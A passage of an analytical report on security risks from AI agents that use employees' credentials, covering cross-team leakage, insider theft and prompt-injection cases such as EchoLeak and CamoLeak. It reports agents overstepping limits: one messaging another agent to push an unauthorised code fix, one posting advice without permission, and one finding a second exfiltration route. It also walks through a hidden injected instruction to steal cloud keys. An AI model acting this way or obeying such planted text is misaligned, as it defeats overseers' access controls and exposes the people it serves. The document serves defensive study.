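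OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming that intruders face the "attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers". It was writing about outside attackers as much as its own models, but its advice implies that those limits had been part of the defence.

### The objection that scripts could always do this

None of this needed AI. Any engineer with a token could have written a script in an afternoon to copy all 400 repositories and search them for passwords. Free tools that do this have existed for years, and 2,000 repositories an hour is slow for them. Scripts with too much access have also caused serious trouble. According to Moazen and colleagues, an attacker tampered with a popular component of GitHub workflows in March 2025 and exposed credentials, in an incident that affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

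The objection is right about the worked example, where a competent insider who wants every password in the code gains very little from an agent. This also means some old remedies still work. Deleting the 12 credentials protects the company equally well against a person, a script and an agent.

An employee could write a script to read everything her credentials could open, but almost nobody did. Honest employees had no use for one, so their access stayed mostly unused. An agent may read widely as a side effect of an ordinary request. When an engineer asks why a test fails, the agent may search the entire codebase for the error message, open the configuration files and perhaps print an access token along the way. The engineer didn't ask it to read so widely and may not know that it did.

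A script also handles only the cases its author foresaw. It can find a string that looks like a key, but it won't read the comment beside it, work out which system the key opens, look up how to log in there and change its approach when the first attempt fails. Security engineers have automated parts of this for systems they already understood. The chain at OpenAI ran through services that nobody had mapped out for the agents beforehand. OpenAI stresses that agents build on each other's progress and combine credentials and permissions into routes whose individual weaknesses look harmless when reviewed separately.

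Agents therefore add little to bulk copying but much more to onward reach, and they add more for the many employees who could never have written the script than for the few who could. They can also make a thief harder to detect. An alert for an account that reads hundreds of repositories in a few minutes used to be fairly good, because apart from a handful of known programs only a thief had reason to do that. If every engineer's agent does the same several times a day, the security team will have to raise the threshold or learn to ignore the alert.

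## When one agent crosses boundaries between teams

An engineer's own agent may read faster than she does and use stored keys to reach more systems, but it starts with her permissions. Companies also run agents that serve a whole team or the whole company, and these can have access that some of their users lack. This matters especially to AI developers, because some of their most valuable secrets are short enough to fit in a chat reply.

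### Five levels of separation

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ask how an AI developer could protect the techniques and know-how that make its models better or cheaper to train. A company can keep a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on a few guarded servers, but know-how is scattered across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and can leak through an overheard phone call. They therefore rely mainly on dividing the know-how into compartments, so that a thief or a disloyal employee gets only part of it.

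It sets out five security levels, each for a more capable attacker than the last. The levels describe what protection would take, not what any company has in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a secret recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed for training, and she needs to know how that reduction depends on the data.

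| Level | Attacker it should stop | What separates the teams | What Dr Chen gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nothing beyond a company login | The full recipe, from the other team's repository |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Informal need-to-know | A summary from the other team's lead, after her manager asks |
| 3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders | Compartments with approved lists, which the access system enforces | A cleaned-up summary, through a logged channel that raises an alert |
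| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | The same summary, after two people approve it, with a marker unique to her copy |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Separate facilities, and staff confined to one compartment | A summary that a security officer has checked, on physical media |

Level 2 depends on managers' judgment, but the rules become formal at level 3. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of the people who may enter and its own nondisclosure agreement, and its systems deny access to any identity that isn't on the list. (One overview in the report puts the lists at level 2, but the detailed description puts them at level 3.) Software also monitors what moves between compartments.

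At level 4, an intruder who controlled every server in Dr Chen's compartment still couldn't read the recipe, because the keys that decrypt it are kept elsewhere. The operating system also tags copies of sensitive files and blocks them from reaching unapproved destinations. At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe.

At level 2 and above, someone on the other team decides how much she needs to know. An agent that could read both teams' files could answer her question without anyone making that decision.

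### An assistant with more access than its users

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include an agent crossing team boundaries among 44 ways that know-how could leak. Suppose a company trains a code assistant on its entire codebase, or lets the assistant search all of it. An engineer starts typing a function, and the assistant completes it with a technique from a repository she cannot open. The assistant has become an intermediary with "broader permissions than any individual user". The leak could be accidental, or an insider could keep prompting the assistant until it revealed something useful.

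The report says that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried that an employee could learn a restricted technique through an AI assistant. The warning seems sound given how such assistants work, but neither of the report's two examples documents this happening. In one, researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and keys from their victims' private repositories, which the victims could already open. In the other, attackers planted files in training data so that completion tools would suggest insecure code.

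If the assistant looks up code when someone asks, software can check the user's permissions before any file reaches the model. But if the model learned the code in training, there is no file to check, and it may reproduce the technique for anyone. According to the report, a company should already, at level 2, keep any model trained on sensitive know-how inside the same security boundary as the know-how itself.

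Intelligence agencies, which also keep information in compartments, have the same difficulty. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," an expert named Harding told Fortune (2026) about such an agent, but an agent given too little information can't do its job.

An agent that runs on Dr Chen's own credentials doesn't have this problem, but it can combine everything she is allowed to see. Up to level 4, one person may be on the lists for several compartments. Suppose she is on the lists for data selection and for unreleased test results. She has probably never combined information from the two. If she asks her agent for a project update, it may read both and put the test results into a document that she then sends to the data team. She was allowed to read everything in the document, but nobody approved sharing the test results with that team.

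### A shared index or memory

Companies often copy documents from many systems into a single index so that an agent can search them together. Each copy has to keep the same permissions as the original, even when those change. If an engineer leaves a project on Monday and the index doesn't update its permissions until Friday, the agent can keep answering her questions about that project until then.

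Memory is harder, because the agent writes it in its own words. After reading a restricted document, it might save a note that a certain change to the training data halves the cost. The note is new text, so nothing marks it as secret unless the software attaches a restriction. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways that memory shared between agents can fail, including unauthorized leakage and "provenance collapse", where the system loses track of where a memory came from. The system then can't work out who should be allowed to read that memory.

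Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that works inside the chat service Slack, keeps most of its notes separate for each channel. In public channels it can also save workspace notes, which it reads in every channel, including private ones. According to Anthropic, if a public channel becomes private, workspace notes already saved from it stay shared until an owner deletes them. This is defensible, since anyone could have read the channel when the notes were saved, but a team that makes its channel private because the work has become sensitive may not think to check for them.

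A company could instead let the agent remember everything and instruct it to withhold what the person asking shouldn't see. Early tests are discouraging. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents that serve people in different roles from one pool of memory. The agents had to be useful, respect each person's access limits and forget what they were told to delete. These aims conflicted across a range of models and memory systems, and the paper concludes that such agents are far from reliable enough for shared use in institutions.

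*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models violated privacy more as interactions went on. The scenarios and users were simulated, and human participants checked only 60 sampled cases, so the size of the effect in a real company is unknown. The experimenters also tried writing the access rules into the prompt and filtering requests, but the results varied so much that they warn against assuming either is enough. Information can also leak without an attacker. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which harmless requests alone passed information between users.

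Checking permissions before anything reaches the model seems much safer than relying on the model to withhold restricted information it has already received.

### A team agent whose users have different access

In a Slack channel, Claude Tag uses accounts that an administrator sets up for it, with permissions that depend on the channel, rather than the access of whoever is asking. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons: agents now keep working long after the person who assigned the task has logged off, and when three engineers and a product manager are directing one agent, it isn't obvious whose permissions should apply.

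According to the post, a channel member who can't open a repository can ask Claude to read it for her if the channel's settings allow Claude to open it.

Tenable, which sells security products and worked with Anthropic on the disclosure, examines the design from outside in *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026). It found no link between the Slack user who makes a request and that user's own permissions in the connected service. Slack's own GitHub integration, by contrast, acts with each user's permissions. If an administrator attaches powerful access to a public channel, anyone who can join the channel can use that access, so whoever manages channel invitations also manages access to code and data, perhaps without realising it.

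An employee who may direct a channel's agent can reach everything the agent can open as well as everything her own account can open. Suppose an engineer can read 400 repositories and the agent can read 60, of which 15 are closed to her (invented numbers). With the agent, she can learn the contents of 415. The company had decided not to show her those 15, and a review of her own account would still find only 400.

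Anthropic suggests that administrators limit each channel to what its least-privileged member may see. This works if every member is allowed to see everything the channel's agent can reach, but employees' permissions rarely form such a neat hierarchy. If one member can open only the training code and another only the evaluation code, there may be no single least-privileged member, and a channel they share can't safely give access to either. Each new member may further reduce what the channel can safely offer, so somebody has to review the settings whenever a person joins.

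Anthropic also plans an optional check under which Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the user's own permissions allow it. The engineer could then use the agent on U ∩ C, the 45 repositories in both sets, and her total would stay at 400. But Claude posts its answers in the channel, so if she asks about a repository that a colleague there isn't allowed to read, the colleague can still read the answer. A complete check would have to cover everyone who can see the reply, which brings back the problem of the shrinking set.

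The accounts behind the agent can also give it more access than they appear to. According to Tenable, some connections, such as Google Drive, reuse the login of the administrator who set them up. If the administrator connected a personal account, people in a shared channel may be able to read whatever the administrator can. Anthropic's post says a shared channel can never give access to someone's private documents, because no personal credentials are involved. That assurance should hold if the administrator connected an account created for the agent.

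Employees can also let Claude use their personal connections for a task in a channel. Anthropic says Claude asks first and doesn't use that access for other people's requests in the thread. Claude sometimes holds the result for the employee to review before posting it. That review matters because the result may come from documents that the employee's colleagues cannot open.

### An agent that both writes and approves a change

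Boundaries between teams also depend on who can change them. At a software company, permissions are often lines in a file, and an edit to that file can give people access to a compartment they were never approved for. Companies therefore apply separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes an important change cannot also approve it, for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder's lock needs two keys. If one copy of an agent writes the change and another copy approves it, the approval may not be an independent judgment, even if the company's records show two accounts.

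*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026), by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes in detail how Anthropic handles agents that cross team boundaries. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, and an internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of all code. The average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. People set the direction and keep final approval.

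Human reviewers had become the bottleneck, so Anthropic sorted its code by risk and reserved human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some codebases always require a person's approval. For other code, Claude can review and merge changes, and people check a sample of its decisions, weighted towards the riskier ones. Teams can also approve their own projects if Claude judges the launch low-risk.

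Several safeguards surround this:

- When an agent proposes a change, several review agents examine it, each with a narrow task and its own context. Conventional scanning tools check it too.
- A new review agent starts by posting comments for people to approve. Anthropic's staff also try to slip malicious changes past it before they trust it.
- Coding agents run on remote machines that can contact only approved internet addresses.
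- Anthropic logs every automated approval, tool call and message between agents. Its security team treats the agents as a new type of insider threat and raises alerts when they misbehave.

Clinton says that the separate reviewers don't share biases and blind spots. Narrow tasks and separate contexts should help, but if the reviewers all run on the same model, they could easily share weaknesses from its training. The published figures don't show whether they do. The share of proposed changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but that doesn't measure how much the reviewers miss. Anthropic also estimates that its current automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is an improvement, since those bugs had all got through before, but by that estimate about two-thirds would still get through. Clinton gives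 no figure for how often the planted malicious changes succeed.

One incident shows how the separation can fail even when each agent's permissions are narrow. Anthropic has an agent that investigates alerts. It can read the logs of live systems, write new documents and post in company channels, but it can't change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance on Slack without being asked and told that instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review step caught the attempt.

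The investigating agent had no stored key that would have let it make the change, but it had permission to message an agent with more authority, which worked nearly as well. Security engineers would call the second agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Nobody seems to have intended a trick here, but the effect would have been the same. Clinton concludes that an agent's boundary must include the other agents it can reach, and that companies should base that boundary on the agent's access and actions, not on its instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. An administrator who listed only the investigating agent's three permissions would have missed this route.

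The protection a human step provides also depends on how carefully that person checks the agent's work. At Meta, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for more than two hours engineers could open large amounts of data they weren't authorized to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* broke the story in The Information, and Meta confirmed the incident. The agent didn't need access to the data to cause the exposure, because an employee with the right permissions acted on its advice.

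### What the levels would stop

The compartments at level 3 would give considerable protection against a shared agent with too much access. If every system checks the access list for its compartment, an agent whose account isn't on the list gets nothing, whoever is asking. The lists are the weak point, because an agent becomes more useful with each compartment it can enter. Teams will be tempted to add its account one by one, and an account on ten lists connects ten compartments. Level 5 confines staff to a single compartment for the most sensitive work, and a company that uses shared agents probably needs that rule for the agents long before it needs it for people.

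The separate keys at level 4 have the same limit. They protect the recipe from an intruder who doesn't hold the key, but an agent with authorized access to both compartments receives readable text from both. Tagging sensitive files might work better, because the tag follows the data into copies. But an agent may read hundreds of files in a session, and the operating system can't easily determine which ones influenced a given sentence. Tagging only some of the agent's later output could leave a paraphrase of sensitive material untagged, while tagging all of it will soon restrict ordinary work too and lead staff to ask for exemptions.

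Level 4 also bans external cloud coding assistants for developers who work with sensitive know-how. The ban would prevent incidents like the one NordLayer described, in which an assistant repeatedly sent a file full of passwords to an outside AI service, but it would do little to stop leaks between teams. The overview uses the word "nonlocal", but the detailed rule covers assistants that communicate with third-party vendors. An AI developer that runs its own model on its own servers could comply fully while giving one internal assistant access to every repository. The ban therefore has the least effect on the companies with the most valuable secrets. Other companies would have to run a model themselves, and it might be weaker than the commercial service they gave up.

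None of the levels offers much protection against an agent that approves its own changes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus on theft and leakage, and cover tampering only where it contributes to those. Their levels are also based on expert judgment rather than tests. They consulted 20 experts at and around a workshop in May 2025, one of whom had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The workshop took place 13 months before Anthropic released Claude Tag, so it's not surprising that the rules for compartments are mostly about people.

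### What separation costs

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 1 and 2 impose little burden, level 3 noticeably limits how people work, and levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation operates. Level 5 would especially hinder AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary against the strongest attackers and very burdensome, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it.

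Agents increase what a company loses by dividing its systems into compartments. Anthropic says that in its own use of Claude Tag, each connected system made the others more useful, and that the teams which benefit most give it generous access from the start. Anthropic sells the product, but the claim is plausible. With ten connected systems, an agent can combine information from 45 pairs. If the company divides them into two compartments of five, each with its own agent, the agents can still read all ten systems between them, but only 20 pairs remain. Some of the lost pairs would never have been useful, and others are combinations the compartments are meant to prevent.

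Under the framework, each organisation decides which know-how deserves which protection, so the company doesn't have to choose one level for everything. A developer could let a shared agent search ordinary product code while giving the team behind the training recipe its own agent, with a separate index and memory, that nobody outside the compartment can query. Dr Chen would then have to go through a person again and wait for the answer.

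## What an agent adds for a malicious employee

Employees stole from AI developers before agents could help them. Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI trade secrets over about a year, ending in April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty*. Bulk copying can be much faster. ITPro's *Laid off Intel engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files* reports Intel's allegation that an engineer copied nearly 18,000 files in four days during his last weeks at the company.

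An agent running on a malicious employee's own credentials is more likely to help her find and understand the data she takes, and to make her intentions harder to prove, than to help her copy it. It gives her no new permissions, and it is hardly better than a storage drive for copying.

### The evidence so far

No court or company seems to have publicly confirmed that an insider used an agent with inherited access to steal or sabotage. The closest case is a disputed lawsuit in Connecticut, in which Cubist, the quantitative trading arm of the investment firm Point72, accuses a former research analyst, Xin Jin, of extracting its source code with AI programs that the company had provided (Steele, 2026, *Investment Firm Says Analyst Used AI To Steal Source Code*).

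*Point72 hired this quant on $400k. He says it’s withholding $30m+* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Cubist counted 4,117 queries in 2,416 sessions with Claude Code and Codex between 28 February and 31 May 2026. Cubist says more than 60 prompts, on eight days, were meant to catalogue and extract a colleague's research. It also alleges that Jin had Claude Code turn the material into "textbook-style chapters for portability", with an 18-month study plan for recreating it. Cubist dismissed him in September, two days after he disclosed that he had accepted a job at a rival.

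Jin denies misusing or removing anything. He says in an affidavit, described in *The cautionary tale of the hedge fund quant and the $30m* (Butcher, 2026), that reading and improving the team's code was his job and that AI agents wrote many of the queries. He says he deleted prompt history and output folders to get rid of hallucinations and unhelpful answers. He also claims that Cubist owes him more than $30 million, some of which may depend on whether the firm had good cause to dismiss him. The court had not decided the claims by 12 November, when Hedgeweek published *Point72 quant claims $30m withheld amid AI code theft dispute*.

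AI played a smaller role in other recent cases. CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026) covers the destruction of US federal databases after a hosting company fired twin brothers. A jury convicted one of them in May. The AI gave advice but had no inherited access. In The National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft*, a lawyer reports several recent enquiries about executives who appear to have taken secrets, perhaps with AI's help, but names no company and confirms none of the thefts.

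The belief that agents help malicious employees is therefore based mostly on inference from how agents work, plus some tests by a company that sells insider monitoring. There is better evidence for accidents, such as the data exposure that Meta confirmed, and for the hijacking of assistants through hidden instructions, which researchers have demonstrated.

### Finding what is worth taking

An employee who steals 18,000 files still has to find out what is in them. At two minutes a file, that would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. An agent can read the files where they are stored and pick out the few that matter, so the employee can take much less. A company whose alarms are triggered by large transfers is then less likely to detect the theft. This is especially a problem for an AI developer, because its secrets can be very short.

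The agent can also explain the material to the employee. If Cubist's account is right, Jin wanted to be able to rebuild a colleague's work, which would have been hard to do from a folder of unfamiliar code. An explanation in new words also resembles the original much less than a copy does, so software that looks for known files may miss it.

These gains depend on how much the employee already knows. A researcher stealing her own team's method can go straight to the right document and probably understands it better than the agent does.

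### Working in unfamiliar systems

An agent can operate systems that a dishonest employee never learned to use. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* describes two tests by DTEX, which sells insider-risk software. Testers directed an agent with an employee's access to gather company data and move it. They used simple, single prompts and spent 10 to 30 minutes preparing. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026) describes another DTEX simulation, in which the agent's first attempt to send the files failed and it found a different way without being told to.

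The tests show that an agent can do this kind of work, but not how much it adds, because neither account reports how long the same testers would have needed by hand.

A newcomer has the most to gain from an agent because she knows the least about where things are, and some newcomers take the job to steal. In 2025 the security company Exabeam hired a North Korean operative using a stolen identity. According to TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam*, he passed the interviews and a background check, then received a laptop and a company account. Exabeam detected him on his first day, after a threat feed linked his username to North Korean activity. The case shows that an outsider can get genuine staff credentials by being hired, though it doesn't involve an agent working under his account.

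An agent might also replace some of the help a thief would need from colleagues. In a lawsuit reported in The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*, Apple alleges that a former engineer, Chang Liu, obtained internal files after leaving for OpenAI, partly through a friend who still worked at Apple and used her own laptop. OpenAI responded that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. An agent can supply a colleague's skill, but it can supply a colleague's access only if it is a team agent with broader permissions than the person directing it. Involving a colleague also carries the risk that they may report the plan.

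### Activity outside working hours

An agent can keep working after the employee goes home. If she works 50 hours a week, an agent running all 168 hours works a little over three times as long. That gain is modest compared with the agent's advantage in reading speed. Working overnight may have a larger effect on detection, since security staff have long treated activity at three in the morning as a reason to look more closely.

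Cubist points out that nearly half of Jin's queries came at weekends or outside normal working hours. That would be a high share for a person typing every query, but a program running evenly through the week would make about 70% of its requests outside a 50-hour working week. The figure therefore means little unless we know how many of the queries came from agents. As more honest employees leave agents running overnight, the time of a request will be weaker evidence of motive.

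### Doubt about who chose an action

An employee caught copying files by hand can say that she needed them for work. If an agent copied them, she can also say that she never asked it to. An investigator who knows of real incidents would find this excuse hard to dismiss. In one, an Anthropic agent asked another agent to change code, though no human had told it to.

The numbers in the Cubist case don't establish whether Jin or software wrote the queries. They average about 26 sessions a day, including weekends, with fewer than two queries per session. Software could produce that pattern, but so could a busy analyst who opened a new session for every question. The 60 or so prompts that Cubist singles out are about 1.5% of the total, and it matters far more who wrote those than who wrote the rest. Butcher notes that it isn't clear whether Jin issued them himself or sub-agents issued them for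 him.

A person may have set the goal behind a prompt that an agent wrote. The instruction "summarise everything the team has tried this year" could come from a conscientious new manager or from someone about to leave for a competitor, and the agent might open the same files for both.

In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's Clinton (2026) holds an employee at the keyboard accountable for whatever an agent does with her credentials, but considers accountability ambiguous when the agent uses her identity in systems she isn't watching. An employer could hold her accountable in both cases and discipline her for the outcome, whatever she intended. If the agent copied data, the employer could also cut off her access without knowing whether she had told it to.

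A court usually needs more proof than a company that only wants to stop a malicious employee. Under the US trade secret laws that The National Law Review summarises, liability for acquiring a secret depends on whether the person knew, or had reason to know, that the means were improper. Doubt about whether she or her agent chose an action therefore helps the employee much more in court.

### Access that continues after the employee leaves

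Former employees can keep access without an agent. Apple alleges that Liu used a software bug to reach its file servers while he was working at OpenAI. But someone has to use that kind of access, whereas an agent on a remote server could keep collecting new material every night while its tokens worked, even if the company had disabled the employee's password and taken back her laptop.

Before anyone knows she is leaving, the employee can also set up an agent to keep running after she is gone. Intel's engineer had more than three weeks between learning he would lose his job and the end of his contract, and an employee who resigns chooses the date herself. No public case seems to involve a departing employee deliberately leaving an agent running, though one could also be left running through ordinary neglect.

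### What works against the employee

The model may refuse to help a malicious employee, an obstacle she wouldn't face if she copied files by hand. If she has to use her company's agent, she can't simply switch to a more compliant one. A warning may not be enough to stop her, though. *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* (Varona, 2026) reports an allegation by the hospitality company Dorsia that a former engineer used a company-paid Claude account to plan his move to a rival and ignored Claude's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information. The danger was apparently clear from that conversation, but an employee who asks for a summary of her own team's research gives the model little reason to refuse, whatever she plans to do with it.

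DTEX's tests suggest that whether an agent refuses depends on the product and the wording. For the simulation in which the agent found a second route, DTEX's testers chose a product with looser safeguards than Claude. In a separate exercise, only a one-line caution to make sure it had permission slowed the agent down.

Prompt records are probably a greater danger to a malicious employee than file server logs, because a log may show that she opened a document, but a prompt can show why. Cubist says it monitors employees' prompts and the answers they receive, and it probably needed the text of those prompts to accuse Jin of preparing a study plan. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* predicts that parties in future trade secret cases will ask for prompt histories, partly as evidence of knowledge and intent. It also describes a February 2026 ruling in which a federal judge found that documents a criminal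 defendant had made with a public AI tool were not privileged, even though he later shared them with his lawyer.

The same record can also clear an honest employee. CyberScoop warns that without a log of prompts, it may be impossible to tell whether an agent acted on its own or followed a malicious instruction. According to Clinton, once an administrator sets up the monitoring feed for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, it includes prompts by default, but Claude Code's feed includes them only if the company chooses. A copy of the log on the employee's laptop is much less useful because she can delete it.

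An agent may also give her away by doing too much. Thousands of queries in three months would stand out in a team that rarely used agents, though less so where everyone does. She could ask it to work slowly, but then she would lose much of its advantage. She also still has to get the material out of the company. Intel's controls blocked the engineer's first attempt to copy a file to an external drive, according to ITPro, and he allegedly succeeded with another device five days later. An agent's skill at finding secrets doesn't get them past such controls, although DTEX's simulation suggests that it may look for another way to get them out.

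### A 67-day response

Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident in 2025, according to Ponemon Institute's *Lessons learned from the 2026 global cost of insider risks* (2026). They contained only 13% of incidents in under 30 days, so a few very long cases don't explain the average. DTEX, which sponsored the research, sells products meant to shorten the delay. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one material insider incident, as Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* explains. Carelessness caused most of the incidents, and the rest involved malicious employees or outsiders who stole credentials, so the 67-day average doesn't measure how long it takes to stop a deliberate thief.

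Even so, a response after 67 days would come far too late to stop bulk theft, whether by hand or by an agent. Intel's engineer allegedly needed four days by hand. In the earlier example of 400 repositories, a person reading 20 an hour would finish in two and a half working days and the agent in 12 minutes.

The agent's speed makes more difference to a company that responds faster. A company that could respond within one eight-hour working day would stop a person without an agent after 160 repositories, but the agent would have read all 400 before most of the security team had seen the alert. In a slower theft such as Ding's, a response 67 days after the first upload would have come about a fifth of the way through his year of copying, but a thief with an agent to find the material might not need a year.

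Clinton concludes that companies need insider-risk programmes that can respond in minutes. To stop an agent that finishes in 12 minutes, software would probably have to suspend the account before anyone had investigated, and honest employees would lose their access whenever the software flagged them by mistake.

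## When an honest employee's agent is hijacked or exceeds its task

An honest employee can cause much of the same harm as a malicious one by asking her agent for help. The agent may follow instructions in something a stranger wrote, or it may choose a destructive way to finish the job. Most of the evidence for both problems shows what could have gone wrong, and only a little records actual losses.

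### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Hardy, describes an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for it to write debugging information to. The compiler also recorded its usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to that directory.

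The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the output file for debugging information. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

None of the obvious repairs worked well. The compiler could have refused to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers sometimes had good reason to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have had to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare authorized it to write the statistics and the customer authorized it to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

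Tymshare first let programs choose between their two authorities before opening a file, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. Under that system, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

An agent with inherited access can also become a confused deputy. It uses the employee's credentials to act for her, but it also reads text by people who have no authority over her systems. Tymshare's engineers could identify which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output. A language model, however, receives the employee's request, a stranger's email and the contents of a private file as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates commands from information. The Frontier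 Model Forum attributes prompt injection to this lack of separation.

Developers have tried several ways to restore it. Some train models to prioritize users' instructions over instructions in outside material, and others add classifiers that look for injected commands. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but the Forum advises against relying on detection alone. A design called CaMeL is closer to Hardy's solution. It turns the user's request into a small program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces its rules outside the model.

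### How a stranger's text becomes an authorised request

Suppose our engineer maintains a public project, and a stranger files a bug report on it. Below the complaint, the stranger includes instructions for any AI system to find the cloud keys on the computer and include them in a reply. The website hides these instructions from human readers. The engineer asks her agent to summarise the week's bug reports.

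The agent fetches the reports with her token, as she wanted, and the harness passes the stranger's text to the model with everything else. If the model follows the hidden passage, it outputs a command to open the key file. The harness runs the command under her account, and the operating system allows it because she has permission to read the file. The agent then posts a reply containing the keys, and the website accepts it because she is allowed to post there.

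Every check has worked correctly, since each tests only whether the engineer has permission, not who originated the request. The logs show an employee reading her own file and answering a bug report, and the stranger has never logged in to any of her company's systems.

The effects of a hijacking can outlast the session. According to the Forum, an agent may save an injected instruction in its memory and act on it in later tasks, even after the original text is gone.

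### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The stranger's plan needed an agent that could read private data, took in untrusted text, and could communicate with the outside world, a combination security engineers call the "lethal trifecta". Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only trusted text, the stranger can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, it may still follow the stranger's instructions, but the data stays inside the company.

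One proposal is therefore to forbid any agent from having all three. An email agent, for instance, might process only messages from known senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. The Forum acknowledges that such limits make agents less useful. Most office jobs involve confidential files, messages from outsiders and replies to them, so an agent using an employee's credentials usually gets all three without anyone deciding that it should.

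It is also hard to list every way an agent can send data out. Email is an obvious one, but loading an image from an outside server also sends that server a request, and the address in the request can carry data. An administrator could block an agent from sending email and overlook the images in its chat window.

The rule protects only against theft. An agent with no outside connection could still delete or alter anything the employee can.

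### EchoLeak and CamoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using material it retrieves from her mail and documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security research group Aim Labs found a way to extract that material. A later case study, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, explains that an outsider needed to send only one specially written email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past several defences in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.

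The reachable data included Outlook messages, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to Rankiteo's *Aim Security*. The researchers objected that an "underprivileged email" should have no connection to privileged data, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports, which is Hardy's complaint about the compiler in new terms. Willison (2025), in a note on Ravia's article, considers EchoLeak an extended version of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. (Willison also coined "lethal trifecta".)

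No one is known to have lost data to EchoLeak. Aim Labs told Microsoft about it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had nothing to install. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had reached users' sensitive data. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". In Reddy and Gujral's subtitle, which calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, "real-world" means that the product was in live use, not that the attack had a victim.

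CamoLeak was also a demonstration. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found it in June 2025, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. The untrusted text was in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. GitHub lets the writer of a pull request include comments that don't appear on the page, but Copilot Chat still received them. When a developer asked Copilot about the pull request, the hidden comment could direct Copilot to search her private repositories. Copilot had access to them because it runs with the permissions of whoever is asking (Dataconomy, 2025).

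Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains how Mayraz extracted the description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project, and SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* adds that he also obtained AWS keys. He got the data out through images in the chat, which GitHub's own image service fetched. These accounts describe only Mayraz's own tests, although Dataconomy's headline attributes the technique to attackers.

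GitHub responded on 14 August by turning off images in Copilot Chat, according to MintMCP. This blocked the route for leaking data, but Copilot could still read both private code and text written by strangers. Mayraz had also shown that hidden comments could steer Copilot's answers to other users, and it is less clear whether the fix stopped that.

EchoLeak remained usable for about four months after its discoverers reported it, and CamoLeak for about two. No victims are known, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a successful attack would look much like an employee using her assistant.

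### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that Amazon distributed to its users as an extension for the code editor VS Code. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the system that built the extension held a GitHub access token with too broad a scope. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it.

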